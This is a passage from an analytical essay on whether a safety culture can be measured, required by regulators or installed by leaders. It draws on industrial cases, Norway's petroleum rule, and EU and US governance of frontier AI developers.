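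Willmott notes that many of the "strong culture" companies in *In Search of Excellence* later ran into serious trouble, which he considers the most damning evidence against the doctrine. This counts against the promise of lasting success, but a company can fail for reasons unrelated to its culture, such as a competitor's better product. Its failure also doesn't show that its managers never shaped the culture. They may have shaped it thoroughly around values that stopped being useful, a risk that Willmott says experienced managers already recognized.

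The general evidence on accidents is thin. The review by Borys, quoted by Hopkins, finds "little evidence of a relationship between safety culture and safety performance". It suggests that companies might do better to change management practices that have an immediate and direct effect on risk. A restaurant owner who followed this advice would buy pans with cooler handles before trying to change how his cooks talk about burns. He would be right to do so, because cooler handles protect the cooks whatever they think of him.

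He would still need to hear about the hazards he hasn't thought of, because a pan can't reveal those. The finding is also weaker than it sounds, because researchers can find a relationship between culture and accidents only if they can measure the culture. If a questionnaire mostly records what employees think it is safe to write down, its results could show little connection with accidents even where the real connection is strong.

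## Whether anyone can tell that a safety culture is in place

A plumber can test a newly installed boiler by lighting it and seeing whether the water gets hot. After two years of work on a safety culture, a manager usually has only the results of a staff questionnaire. If those results don't show whether the culture is there, she can't know that she has installed it.

### What a questionnaire captures

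In a typical safety questionnaire, employees mark how far they agree with statements about things like time pressure, training and equipment. Researchers group statements that tend to get similar answers into a few factors and score each factor. According to Glendon and Stanton, questionnaires measure a middle level of culture, made up of attitudes and perceptions, that lies between visible conduct and core values. Researchers often survey staff during a reorganization, when worry about jobs may affect the answers. Surveys are still popular, and the EU's Code of Practice lists them among its signs of a healthy risk culture.

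Another problem is that managers usually want one number for the whole organization, which can hide differences between departments. Suppose a restaurant's ten cooks rate its openness at 2 out of 10 and its ten waiters rate it at 8. The average is 5, which matches neither group's rating. If the waiters later raise their rating to 10, the average rises to 6, even though the cooks still hide their burns. Glendon and Stanton say that adding up scores across departments presupposes the functionalist approach, because it treats the organization as having a single culture and doesn't allow for subcultures.

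Reporting each department's scores separately would help, but subcultures don't always match departments. At the AI company where any employee can halt a launch, the frightened recruits might be scattered across every department, and each department's average would hide them. Equal scores can also mean different things. If the survey included the statement "Anyone here can halt a launch", the testers would agree because they believe it, the engineers because it is in the handbook, and the recruits because they doubt that the survey is anonymous.

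### Two measures at one organization

Glendon and Stanton surveyed an industrial organization in 1994 and 1997 and also measured its safety in another way, so the case is a good test of what a questionnaire can show. Employees rated 58 items on a nine-point scale, and the items were grouped into eight factors, including work pressure, working relationships, protective equipment and spare parts. Seven factors improved by a statistically significant amount, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such differences. The exception was safety policy and procedures, which staff continued to rate highly. Work pressure was among the seven but remained a problem, so a statistically significant improvement can still leave a bad situation.

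For the second measure, analysts broke jobs into steps and listed the errors someone could plausibly make at each step. They rated an error's probability as low if nobody had known it to happen, medium if it had happened, and high if it happened often. They called an error critical if it could reasonably lead to a serious incident. Between 1994 and 1997, the potential for critical errors fell by more than half.

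The agreement between the two measures makes it more likely that the organization really became safer, but it is weaker evidence that the culture changed. If engineers replace a valve with one that fits only the right way round, the potential for error falls whatever anybody believes, and staff will truthfully give their equipment a better rating. The staff's greater confidence in 1997 may also have led them to answer the other questions more favorably. And the comparison was between two samples, so some of the unhappiest employees of 1994 may have left. Glendon and Stanton surmise that both measures reflect a change in the underlying culture, but they say that such an analysis can't necessarily establish what caused what.

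### When a survey and an investigation disagree

Snorre Alpha, an offshore platform in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, had good results in a 2003 survey of its safety culture and came close to catastrophe in 2004. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey with the reports of two investigations into the incident.

Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe the incident. The operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, and a cloud of gas engulfed the platform but did not catch fire. Helicopters took most of the staff to nearby platforms. About 35 people stayed behind, turned the main power back on and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until it was under control.

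The investigators' findings contradicted the survey, so anyone who had relied on it in 2003 would have been badly misled about the platform.

Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, had a similar opportunity at a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. They suspected that Antonsen's survey, with its five-point scale, had lacked detail. Their own survey had 28 items, each with five short descriptions of life in the squadron, and respondents chose the one that fitted best. Each description stood for a rung on a maturity ladder, but the descriptions were neutrally worded and randomly ordered. Of the squadron's 76 members, 31 replied. On one item, 87 per cent chose the top rung, on which all employees can judge safety for themselves and act accordingly.

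A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The crew had refused their assigned parking spot because it looked too tight, and the marshaller guiding them walked off in irritation. The copilot then saw the post but didn't mention it because he thought it was far enough away. The squadron had scored well on empowerment and openness in the survey, but Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the investigators had found these same aspects of the culture among the causes, and they say the survey "inversely" predicted the outcome.

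That claim goes too far, because to show inverse prediction they would need evidence that squadrons with poor scores have fewer accidents, and they studied one squadron and one accident. They themselves matched the investigators' findings to the rungs, and they admit that the copilot's silence might show a lack of openness or only that he saw no need to speak. Accident investigators look for what went wrong, and they might find similar silences in many crews that parked safely.

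The survey also contained a warning in one item, where the most common answer, from 39 per cent of respondents, was that nothing changes after someone writes a safety report. The investigators noted that a helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years before. A commander might have learned more from reading the answers to each item than from asking which rung the squadron was on.

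Antonsen thinks it makes sense to trust the investigation over the survey, since organizations take investigations more seriously and carry them out more thoroughly. But investigators can also misjudge culture, and *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of the Norwegian petroleum industry, raises the same concern as Hopkins, that blaming culture may end the search for causes too early. The two cases show that a high score doesn't rule out serious trouble, but they don't show how often a high score misleads.

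Both cases also show that rule-breaking is hard to score. Crews at the bottom of the squadron's ladder break rules because nobody will catch them, while crews at the top break them because their superiors trust them to recognize when a rule doesn't fit. The people who saved Snorre Alpha violated several safety regulations in doing so. An observer with a checklist would record a broken rule in each case, but would need to know what the crew thought they were doing to place it correctly on the ladder.

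### Watching, asking and reading

Interpretive researchers try to find this out by observing people at work, interviewing them and reading the documents they produce. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, gives an example of what a questionnaire can miss. A 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration used both questionnaires and interviews, and their results differed. The administration worked hard to correct the problems, but a 2011 follow-up study suggested that its corrective actions had the same organizational shortcomings they were meant to fix. In the same way, an office that communicates badly might fail to tell its staff about a plan to improve communication. Rolfsen advised understanding the values and assumptions behind everyday practice before starting more specific measures.

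Glendon and Stanton describe an ambitious way to study an organization's safety culture, adapted from a proposal for studying office technology. Researchers would move into a department and share some of its work while normal business continued. The employer would rewrite job descriptions so that staff spent the last half hour of each day talking with the researchers about safety. The researchers would also chat about family and life outside work, hoping that these sessions would come to resemble the conversations people have with their partners when they get home.

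Half an hour a day is about 6 per cent of an eight-hour shift, not counting the researchers' time. The employer also decides which department the researchers can study, and might well choose one it is proud of. Staff may behave better while somebody is watching, although few people can keep that up for months. Documents help because people wrote them before the researcher arrived, but a company's lawyers may have taught its staff what not to write.

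The results also depend on the observer. Glendon and Stanton cite a comparison of three qualitative methods in which raters agreed poorly even when they used the quickest and most informative one. If two ethnographers study different companies and one comes back more worried, a board can't easily tell whether the difference lies in the companies or the ethnographers. Sending both researchers to both companies would help but would double the cost. Glendon and Stanton therefore expect researchers will have to combine methods. Questionnaires and interviews are likely to fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a better score on either.

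### How outsiders judge AI developers

People who rate AI developers from outside usually have much less evidence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is a "strong risk culture". For each company and criterion, they quoted the relevant passages, explained how far these met the criterion, gave a score and suggested improvements. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

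This method measures espoused values, like the restaurant's notice about staff welfare. A company can raise its score for risk culture by adding a good paragraph on the subject to its framework, even if nobody there does anything differently. But if the framework doesn't mention it, the company will score badly even if its engineers argue about safety every day.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice. Reading the frameworks is a sensible way to learn what they commit companies to, which was the study's aim, but it works better for some criteria than for others. A framework is fairly good evidence of whether a company has created the post of executive risk officer, for example, and the median score on that criterion was zero. But a reader who sees a percentage beside "strong risk culture" could easily mistake it for a measurement of the company.

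The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public material on nine companies and sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven experts then graded the companies. One of the 37 indicators covers a company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers, separately from the quality of its whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but the index criticizes the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

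How a company treats its critics is better evidence of its culture than what it promises them. But outsiders see only the cases that become public. A company whose employees are too frightened to complain may have as clean a record as one whose managers deal with complaints promptly. The index's survey doesn't solve this problem, because the company answers it, not a sample of its staff. The experts also grade whole domains, using their own weights, so Anthropic's B for governance and accountability isn't a grade for its culture.

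In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to companies' confidential information. They found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 focused on AI models and rarely covered safety culture. Their proposal has four levels of assurance, and its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Main evidence about the organization |
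|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's written statements, its organization chart, and interviews with key staff about governance |
| 2 | Months | About $1 million or more | Records of decisions and escalated concerns, information on past incidents, and interviews across several functions |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Interviews with all relevant staff, major decisions as they happen, and internal communications about safety |
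| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independent audit teams and unannounced inspections |

At the first level, auditors largely take the company's word. At the second, they would compare its written policies with how people actually make decisions, which could reveal rules that people don't follow. They would still have to assume that the parts of the company they sampled were typical, which is risky if the company has strong subcultures. Brundage and colleagues include a company-wide assessment of safety culture only at the third level, which they thought might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

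These auditors would use many of an ethnographer's methods, but they would also have power over the company, which may affect what employees tell them. An employee who knows that her interview could delay a release, or annoy the manager who wants it, has good reason to choose her words carefully. She might tell an ethnographer more, because an ethnographer can't delay the release. But an auditor can demand the log of escalated concerns, which an ethnographer can only request.

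Brundage and colleagues also count safety culture among the slower-changing things that auditors can examine periodically. Periodic examination seems reasonable for an old refinery, but less so for a company that doubles its staff in a year.

### What would count for each view

To test the functionalist view, leaders who say they are installing a reporting culture have to write down, before the programme starts, which practices they expect, who will adopt them and roughly when. The view would gain support if those practices appeared as predicted and did not appear in similar companies without the programme. It would gain more if the practices lasted after the chief executive who introduced them had left. A better survey score would add little, because staff learn which answers management wants.

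The interpretive view predicts that the same change will have different results in similar companies. To support this view, the results would have to match what staff believed before the change, since unmeasured differences in pay or workload could also make results differ.

Researchers could also test the two views against each other. Suppose several AI developers adopt the rule that any employee may halt a launch. One forecaster gets the text of the rule, the bonus scheme and the survey scores for each company. A second gets the same material plus an ethnographer's notes on how different groups talk about management's earlier promises. Both predict who will halt launches over the next year, and why. If the notes make no difference to the forecasts, they are hard to justify for this purpose. If they consistently improve the forecasts, employees' interpretations affect conduct in ways that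 the usual variables don't capture. A functionalist could reply that she will measure those interpretations too, but she would need the ethnographer to do so.

There are only a few frontier developers, so such a test would take years to produce a convincing result. In the meantime, the most useful cases are those where an employee raises a concern that will cost the company money. An auditor with enough access can find out whether the concern reached somebody who could act on it, whether the company delayed the launch, and how the employee's career had fared a year later. The number of concerns raised is much harder to interpret. It might go up because staff trust the system more, because more things are going wrong, or because a manager has set a target for reports.

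## Whether regulators can require a safety culture

A regulator can order a company to promote a safety culture even if it can't tell whether the company has one. Norway's petroleum regulator did this in 2001, and several groups of researchers have since studied what happened. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers now includes a similar clause.

### The Norwegian rule

Under the rule of August 2001, a company in the petroleum industry "shall encourage and promote a sound health, environment and safety culture". The culture was to cover all the company's activities and help make everyone take responsibility for health, safety and the environment. *Regulating the Intangible*, an interview study of the rule's effects, dates the rule to 2002, when the regulator also published guidelines for interpreting it.

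Neither the rule nor the guidelines defined a sound culture, and the pamphlet the regulator then issued left each company to decide for itself. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* points out that the pamphlet also contained several definitions that don't fit together. The pamphlet described culture as a group's knowledge, values and attitudes, then added technology, economics and law, and later compared culture to a glass through which people see the world. With such varied definitions, a company could use the pamphlet to justify almost any programme.

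Norway's petroleum rules generally state a goal and let each company choose how to meet it. This works well for a pressure valve, because the company can test the valve and show an inspector the result. But nobody had defined a sound culture, so neither the company nor the inspector could show whether the company had one. The inspector would have found it even harder to justify a fine for having the wrong culture.

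Taken literally, though, the rule requires companies only to encourage a sound culture. A company could do that and still have a poor one. A regulator can therefore write such a rule without believing that managers can install a culture.

### How the companies understood it

The regulator wanted companies to examine their management, working conditions and how one part of an organization affects another. Many companies instead adopted behaviour-based safety programmes, which aim to correct the attitudes and conduct of front-line workers. One official interviewed for *Regulating the Intangible* remembered T-shirts with the words "I am responsible for safety here". Consultants were already selling such programmes, and the rule gave companies a new reason to buy them.

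The regulator was in much the same position as the chief executive who announced that any employee could halt a launch. It had issued one text, and the companies interpreted it through their existing habits. Some of the regulator's own writing made the rule easier to misread. The rule contained the word "everyone", and *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* shows that accident investigators were using "culture" mainly when they found workers breaking procedures. A safety manager who read the rule and the investigators' reports could reasonably conclude that the regulator wanted workers to follow procedures.

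The regulator rewrote the rule in 2011. Companies now have to encourage a sound culture "through continuous work to reduce risk", and the rule no longer includes the word "everyone". A good culture was originally supposed to make people take responsibility, but now the daily work of reducing risk is supposed to produce the culture, which is close to Hopkins's advice to change practices first. New guidelines added that culture develops between people in the conditions they work under and is not an individual quality. The regulator took ten years to correct the wording, even though it met the industry regularly and knew early on that companies had misunderstood.

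### Trying to enforce it

In November 2002 a worker died between two containers during a lifting operation on an offshore installation. The regulator's investigators found that crews had often broken procedures together and had reported too little. Managers had known about the violations and done nothing. The investigators concluded that the safety culture was poor and that this violated the new rule.

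*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* calls this reasoning a fallacy, because many violations don't prove a poor culture, even if a poor culture would lead to many violations. This objection is a little strict, since doctors reason the same way when they infer measles from spots, and they are often right. But the inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations. The investigators' own list of causes included inadequate training, weak supervision and deficient procedures, any of which might have been enough to produce the violations. The list also included culture, so the investigators treated the violations as evidence of a poor culture while also using that culture to explain the violations.

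The investigators also had to show that the company had failed to encourage a good culture, because a company can encourage a good culture and still have a poor one. Their evidence for this was better than they seem to have realized. Managers who know that crews are breaking lifting procedures and do nothing are not encouraging a sound culture, however culture is defined.

The word also caused trouble outside the courtroom. Newspapers reported on the poor cultures of companies named in the early investigations, and one company's share price fell. Trade unions thought the regulator had insulted their members. In *Culture sécurité, du débat scientifique a l’expérience de régulation norvégienne* (Le Coze and Perinet, 2010), officials recall that BP reacted very badly when a report on a serious incident called its safety culture bad. The regulator stopped making such sweeping judgments based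 on a single incident.

The regulator also adopted a policy of not basing orders on the culture rule. Investigators considered using the concept in three cases in 2012 and 2013, but two of their reports don't contain the word "culture", and the third contains it once. One official who strongly defends the rule told the interviewers that he or she hoped the regulator would never base a decision on it.

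### What the rule achieved

An unenforced rule can still have effects, and *Regulating the Intangible* looked for them. The researchers interviewed eight people at the regulator and 13 from the industry, for about an hour each. They asked officials how the rule was introduced and used, and company representatives about the safety programmes at three Norwegian oil companies.

The study found that the rule was unsuited to "command and control", in which inspectors check compliance and punish breaches, but useful for drawing attention to informal matters that engineers tended to overlook. Some officials had feared that their colleagues would turn culture into a checklist. According to the interviews, that didn't happen, and engineers who had disliked the rule slowly came to find it useful. One said they could now defend it "from here to eternity", though reaching that point had taken a long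 time.

The rule also gave officials a legal basis for raising new subjects with new people. They began asking top managers what information they received that showed how things were actually going. The managers couldn't answer, and could only point to their monthly accident statistics. This is a good question because there is no prescribed answer for a company to copy from a consultant, and because a manager who can't answer it learns that he lacks this information.

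Regulations had also used vague terms before. Norway's petroleum rules already required all activities to be "prudent", and maritime rules refer to "good seamanship". The comparison only partly supports the defenders of the culture rule. Mariners have argued about seamanship for centuries and can often agree that a particular manoeuvre was bad, but the oil companies and the regulator had no similar history of agreeing about culture.

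The study is good evidence that the rule changed conversations inside the regulator and between the regulator and senior managers. It is much weaker evidence that the rule changed a culture, and it provides no evidence about accidents. The researchers chose interviewees who had worked with the rule or with culture programmes and so had some reason to think their work was worthwhile. The researchers interviewed no front-line workers, who could have said whether anything had changed for them. Some company representatives said they would have run their programmes without the rule.

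### The case for sticking to rules

Most researchers who have written about the rule are more doubtful. Karlsen and Valen (2011) called it closer to political rhetoric and "window dressing" than to real regulation. Kringen, who studied the regulator in 2005 and 2006, wrote that its strategy gradually lost force, partly because nobody had worked out how the rule should fit with the existing ones. He thought the concept could confuse people and distract them from more tangible matters, but he credited the experiment with encouraging reflection.

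Grote and Weichbrodt (2013) went furthest, advising regulators to stay away from safety culture and stick to rules. They argued that trying to understand and use the concept takes attention away from more obvious dangers. An inspector discussing what culture means, for example, has less time to check valves. *Regulating the Intangible* concedes that the Norwegian rule may have drawn some attention away from design and technical safety, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

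Le Coze and Perinet met five people at the regulator and heard about both the confusion and the useful discussions that the rule had started. They concluded that a regulator could simply state what it expects at each level of a company, which would keep most of the benefit without using the word "culture". It could expect directors, for example, to know what happens in daily operations and to explain how they find out. An inspector could still ask the question about the manager's desk under such a rule.

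The Norwegian regulator moved in this direction when it developed a framework for managing "barriers", the technical and organizational defences that stop a fault from becoming an accident. The framework includes workload, attitudes and culture among the conditions that affect whether a barrier works. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* reports that, according to officials, companies found the framework easier to use because it contained concrete requirements.

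This seems to support the sceptics, but the officials also said that the new framework grew partly out of their experience with the culture rule. Working with the vague rule may have taught them which precise questions to ask. They may also have preferred to remember a disappointing experiment as a useful step, and the interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Other countries might not get the same benefits. Norwegian unions, companies and officials have long worked together on safety. The regulator also influences who receives future exploration licences, so a company has a strong reason to answer politely even when no order is likely. If a regulator lacks that influence, companies might ignore a rule it doesn't intend to enforce.

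### Nuclear and financial supervision

The IAEA's advisers introduced the term "safety culture", but according to *Regulating the Intangible*, the agency's guidance advises regulators not to set detailed requirements for it or try to regulate it as a whole. It recommends that they instead place a general requirement on management systems and keep up a dialogue with the operator, who remains responsible for safety.

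The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a similar approach in its Safety Culture Policy Statement of 2011. The statement describes a safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit to putting safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits, such as a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns. The statement sets out the commission's expectations but isn't a regulation, so the commission can't fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude.

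The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a plant for retaliating against a worker who raises a safety concern, because a regulation forbids that. It can also act on less formal evidence. In 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at the Watts Bar nuclear plant did not feel free to raise concerns, and asked what the company would do about it. The commission could identify this fear in one group of workers without having to judge the culture of the whole plant.

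Financial supervisors began paying attention to culture after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, published guidance on risk culture with four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The Board told supervisors not to treat these as a checklist. The Dutch central bank went further and employed psychologists, who interview bank staff and observe board meetings. Watching directors discuss a risky loan is much closer to ethnography than reading the bank's policy on risky loans, although directors are presumably more guarded when a supervisor is present.

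Supervisors visit banks and nuclear plants often and can put pressure on them in many ways short of a fine. A bank's supervisor, for instance, can demand that it hold more capital. Nonbinding guidance on culture probably works better when the company knows that the supervisor has other powers.

### Measure 8.3 of the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU Code promise in Measure 8.3 to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced" approach to it. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Code doesn't define a healthy risk culture, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives seven examples of indicators. The first three resemble the Financial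 Stability Board's tone from the top, communication and challenge, and incentives, so the drafters seem to have learned from financial supervision.

Some of the indicators are statements by leaders, some are structures such as reporting lines and pay, some are practices, and one concerns what employees perceive.

| Indicator, in short | Kind | How a company could appear to meet it |
|---|---|---|
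| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Statement | Send an email to all staff |
| The company allows staff to discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Practice | Invite questions after making the decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk and biased assessments | Structure | Create an independent team whose findings nobody has to consider |
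| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Perception | Remind staff of the right answers a week before the survey |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | Practice | Encourage many trivial reports and close them quickly |
| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and keeps the policy available | Statement | Put a link on the website |
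| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | Practice | Let a career stall without giving a reason |

The two statements are the easiest to verify but reveal the least about a culture. Stelling and colleagues, who rated companies' published frameworks, gave xAI 50 per cent for its leaders' commitment to managing risk, partly because its framework says that it "seriously considers safety and security". Almost any company could write that sentence, yet the raters judged that most companies neglected risk culture, and eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or lower on one of its components.

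Structures are harder to fake, since someone has to write the contracts and bonus schemes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects leaders' commitment and incentives with how risk policies work in practice. But an inspector who reads a bonus scheme still has to find out whether anyone believes it. An AI developer might stop paying bonuses for early launches but keep promoting people who launch early.

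The survey indicator has all the weaknesses of safety questionnaires, and a company that knows a regulator will see the results also has a reason to influence the answers. The survey would be more useful as a private warning. If half the staff on one team say they don't know how to report a concern, a manager should want to know, and she is more likely to find out if the results stay inside the company.

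Practices are the most informative, especially the last indicator, on retaliation, because employees across a company can learn from a single act of retaliation what management thinks of bad news. The indicator protects anyone "publishing or providing" information "to competent authorities", but it isn't clear whether this covers an employee who publishes her concerns in a newspaper. The Code leaves other legal duties in place, including those under the EU's directive on whistleblowers, so a company can't treat this indicator as the limit of what it owes its staff.

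The seven indicators in Measure 8.3 are only examples, so a small company can promote a healthy culture in its own way. But a company that does badly on one indicator can answer that it was never obliged to meet it, though it would have more trouble explaining why it did badly on all seven.

### The measures next to it

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code calls for a risk culture "beyond these formal structures". If structure builds culture, as the BP manager said, the formal structures may do more to build that culture than the Code's clause about it.

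Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Part of the board or another independent body oversees the risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the company's risk management. Someone else assures the board that the whole process is adequate. Measure 8.2 adds that these people need suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

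The monitoring executive's position resembles that of BP's safety managers after the 2010 blowout. An official can check the arrangement using an organization chart and a few job descriptions, without a theory of culture. If the same vice-president is in charge of both launching models and monitoring their risks, the company has broken its promise to separate the two jobs.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that clarification is most needed there. It gives a detailed checklist for that measure but only priorities for the other two. A checklist for culture would invite companies to tick the boxes, which Norwegian officials had feared from their own inspectors. So although "healthy risk culture" might seem to need more clarification than a division of responsibilities,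 leaving the culture clause loose may be the better choice, provided that somebody at the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, knows what to ask.

Under the Code, signatories also have to keep track of the key decisions in their management of systemic risk and give the AI Office that information on request. With these records, an official could pick one launch, find out who objected to it, and follow the objection until someone accepted or rejected it. This would show more about how a company treats disagreement than its survey results and whistleblower policy together.

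### What the Commission can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the 21 companies that have signed it in full. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and prove their compliance in another way.

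Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies with the Act, but the Code itself says that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't explicitly require a healthy culture, so the Commission would find it hard to fine a company just for a poor risk culture. It would have a stronger case if it could show that the company had assessed a risk badly, and evidence about the company's culture might help explain the failure.

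The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

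None of these subjects is culture, but a later request came closer to it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The changes a company makes after a frightening mistake are fairly good evidence of what it has learned. The request would be more useful if the Commission also asked who first noticed the problem and what happened when they spoke up.

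However, the companies write the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several European groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to use all its powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already reported criticism that the EU was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

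Checking a culture would take even more people than checking test results, and they would need different expertise. Norway's petroleum regulator hired a social scientist soon after introducing its rule, and later hired a second. An AI Office staffed only by engineers and lawyers might well finish its questions about models and contracts before asking whether anyone was afraid to speak up.

### Rules in the United States

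American lawmakers have mostly avoided the word "culture" and instead regulated how companies treat people who raise concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their directors and officers every quarter. The monthly updates give employees who fear being ignored some evidence of whether anyone has read their reports. The law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so a product engineer who discovers a danger may have less protection.

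New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 72 hours. This deadline can affect a culture indirectly, because a company needs employees who tell their managers about incidents quickly in order to meet it.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are all structures, and without a penalty for dropping them, they depend on the companies continuing to want them.

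### What each view would have a regulator do

A functionalist regulator would choose a few structures and practices that she thinks produce a safe culture, write them into rules and punish breaches. She would probably keep California's anonymous channel and Europe's independent monitoring executive, and drop the email about tone. She would also check whether companies that adopted them had fewer serious incidents afterwards, and change the list if they didn't. Her main risk is that a company will adopt every structure on the list while its staff work as they did before.

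An interpretive regulator would spend more time finding out how people understood the rules. She would have asked Norwegian safety managers what they thought a "sound culture" was before publishing the rule, which might have prevented some of the safety-culture T-shirts. The officials whom Le Coze and Perinet met had arrived at a similar approach through experience. They thought that considering culture mostly meant asking whether procedures made sense to the people who had to follow them.

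A regulator, like an auditor, would get more guarded answers because she has power over the company. As one remedy, *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* recommends separating investigations that look for violations from those meant to help the industry learn. In Norwegian transport, the police look for violations, while an independent board runs the investigations meant for learning. The EU's information requests serve both purposes, so companies will probably have their lawyers write the replies.

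A functionalist regulator and an interpretive one would both support a ban on retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns. The functionalist would expect the ban to remove an incentive to stay silent. The interpretive regulator would support it because staff judge from what happens around them whether openness is welcome, and retaliation is the sign they are least likely to explain away.

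The health inspector who wants the restaurant's cooks to report their burns could use both approaches. She can forbid the owner to punish cooks for reporting, require him to keep a log, and fine him if he doesn't. A few months later, she can ask the cooks, away from the owner, what they think the log is for. If they believe he uses it to decide who to sack, she knows its entries are incomplete. She can then look into the last few dismissals without deciding what kind of culture the kitchen has.

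## Whether boards and leaders can install a safety culture in an AI developer

If anyone can install a safety culture in an AI developer, its leaders can. A regulator can forbid them to punish employees, but it can't choose who works at the company or who gets promoted. The leaders can, and they also decide what happens when a cautious choice will cost the company money.

### Telling the two views apart

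The two views often explain the same result equally well, as they did at Avatar. To tell them apart, an observer must compare groups that face the same intervention but have different memories of management. Functionalists expect such groups to respond alike, while interpretive scholars expect their responses to depend on those memories.

| Lever | The functionalist expects | The interpretive scholar expects | What would tell them apart |
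|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and hiring | People chosen for their concern about safety will act on it | Recruits will learn from colleagues what "safety" means here | Whether a recruit's interview score or her first team better predicts who later raises costly concerns |
| Pay and promotion | Staff will do more of what the company rewards | Staff will guess why someone got the reward, and act on the guess | Whether teams with the same bonus but different memories of past promotions respond alike |
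| Authority to stop a launch | Staff will use a clear rule that carries no penalty | Some groups will see protection in the rule and others a trap | Whether groups that watched the same halt are equally willing to call the next one |
| Reporting line of safety staff | Objections will reach the top more often | Engineers will confide in safety staff they see as allies and tidy up for those they see as inspectors | Whether teams under the same reporting line bring problems forward equally early |
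| Board committees | A committee with power and information will catch what managers miss | Staff will approach it only if they think it is separate from management | Which groups take concerns to the committee directly |
| Leaders' conduct when safety costs money | Repeated costly choices will teach staff the company's priorities | The same choice will look like conviction to some and publicity to others | Whether staff's private explanations of a pause predict what they do at the next deadline |

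No AI developer seems to have published a comparison of this kind. The public evidence mostly shows which measures leaders have taken, and occasionally how some of their staff reacted.

### Founding and hiring

Anthropic's founders had nearly ideal conditions for installing a culture because, like the boarding school's founder, they were starting from scratch. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start.

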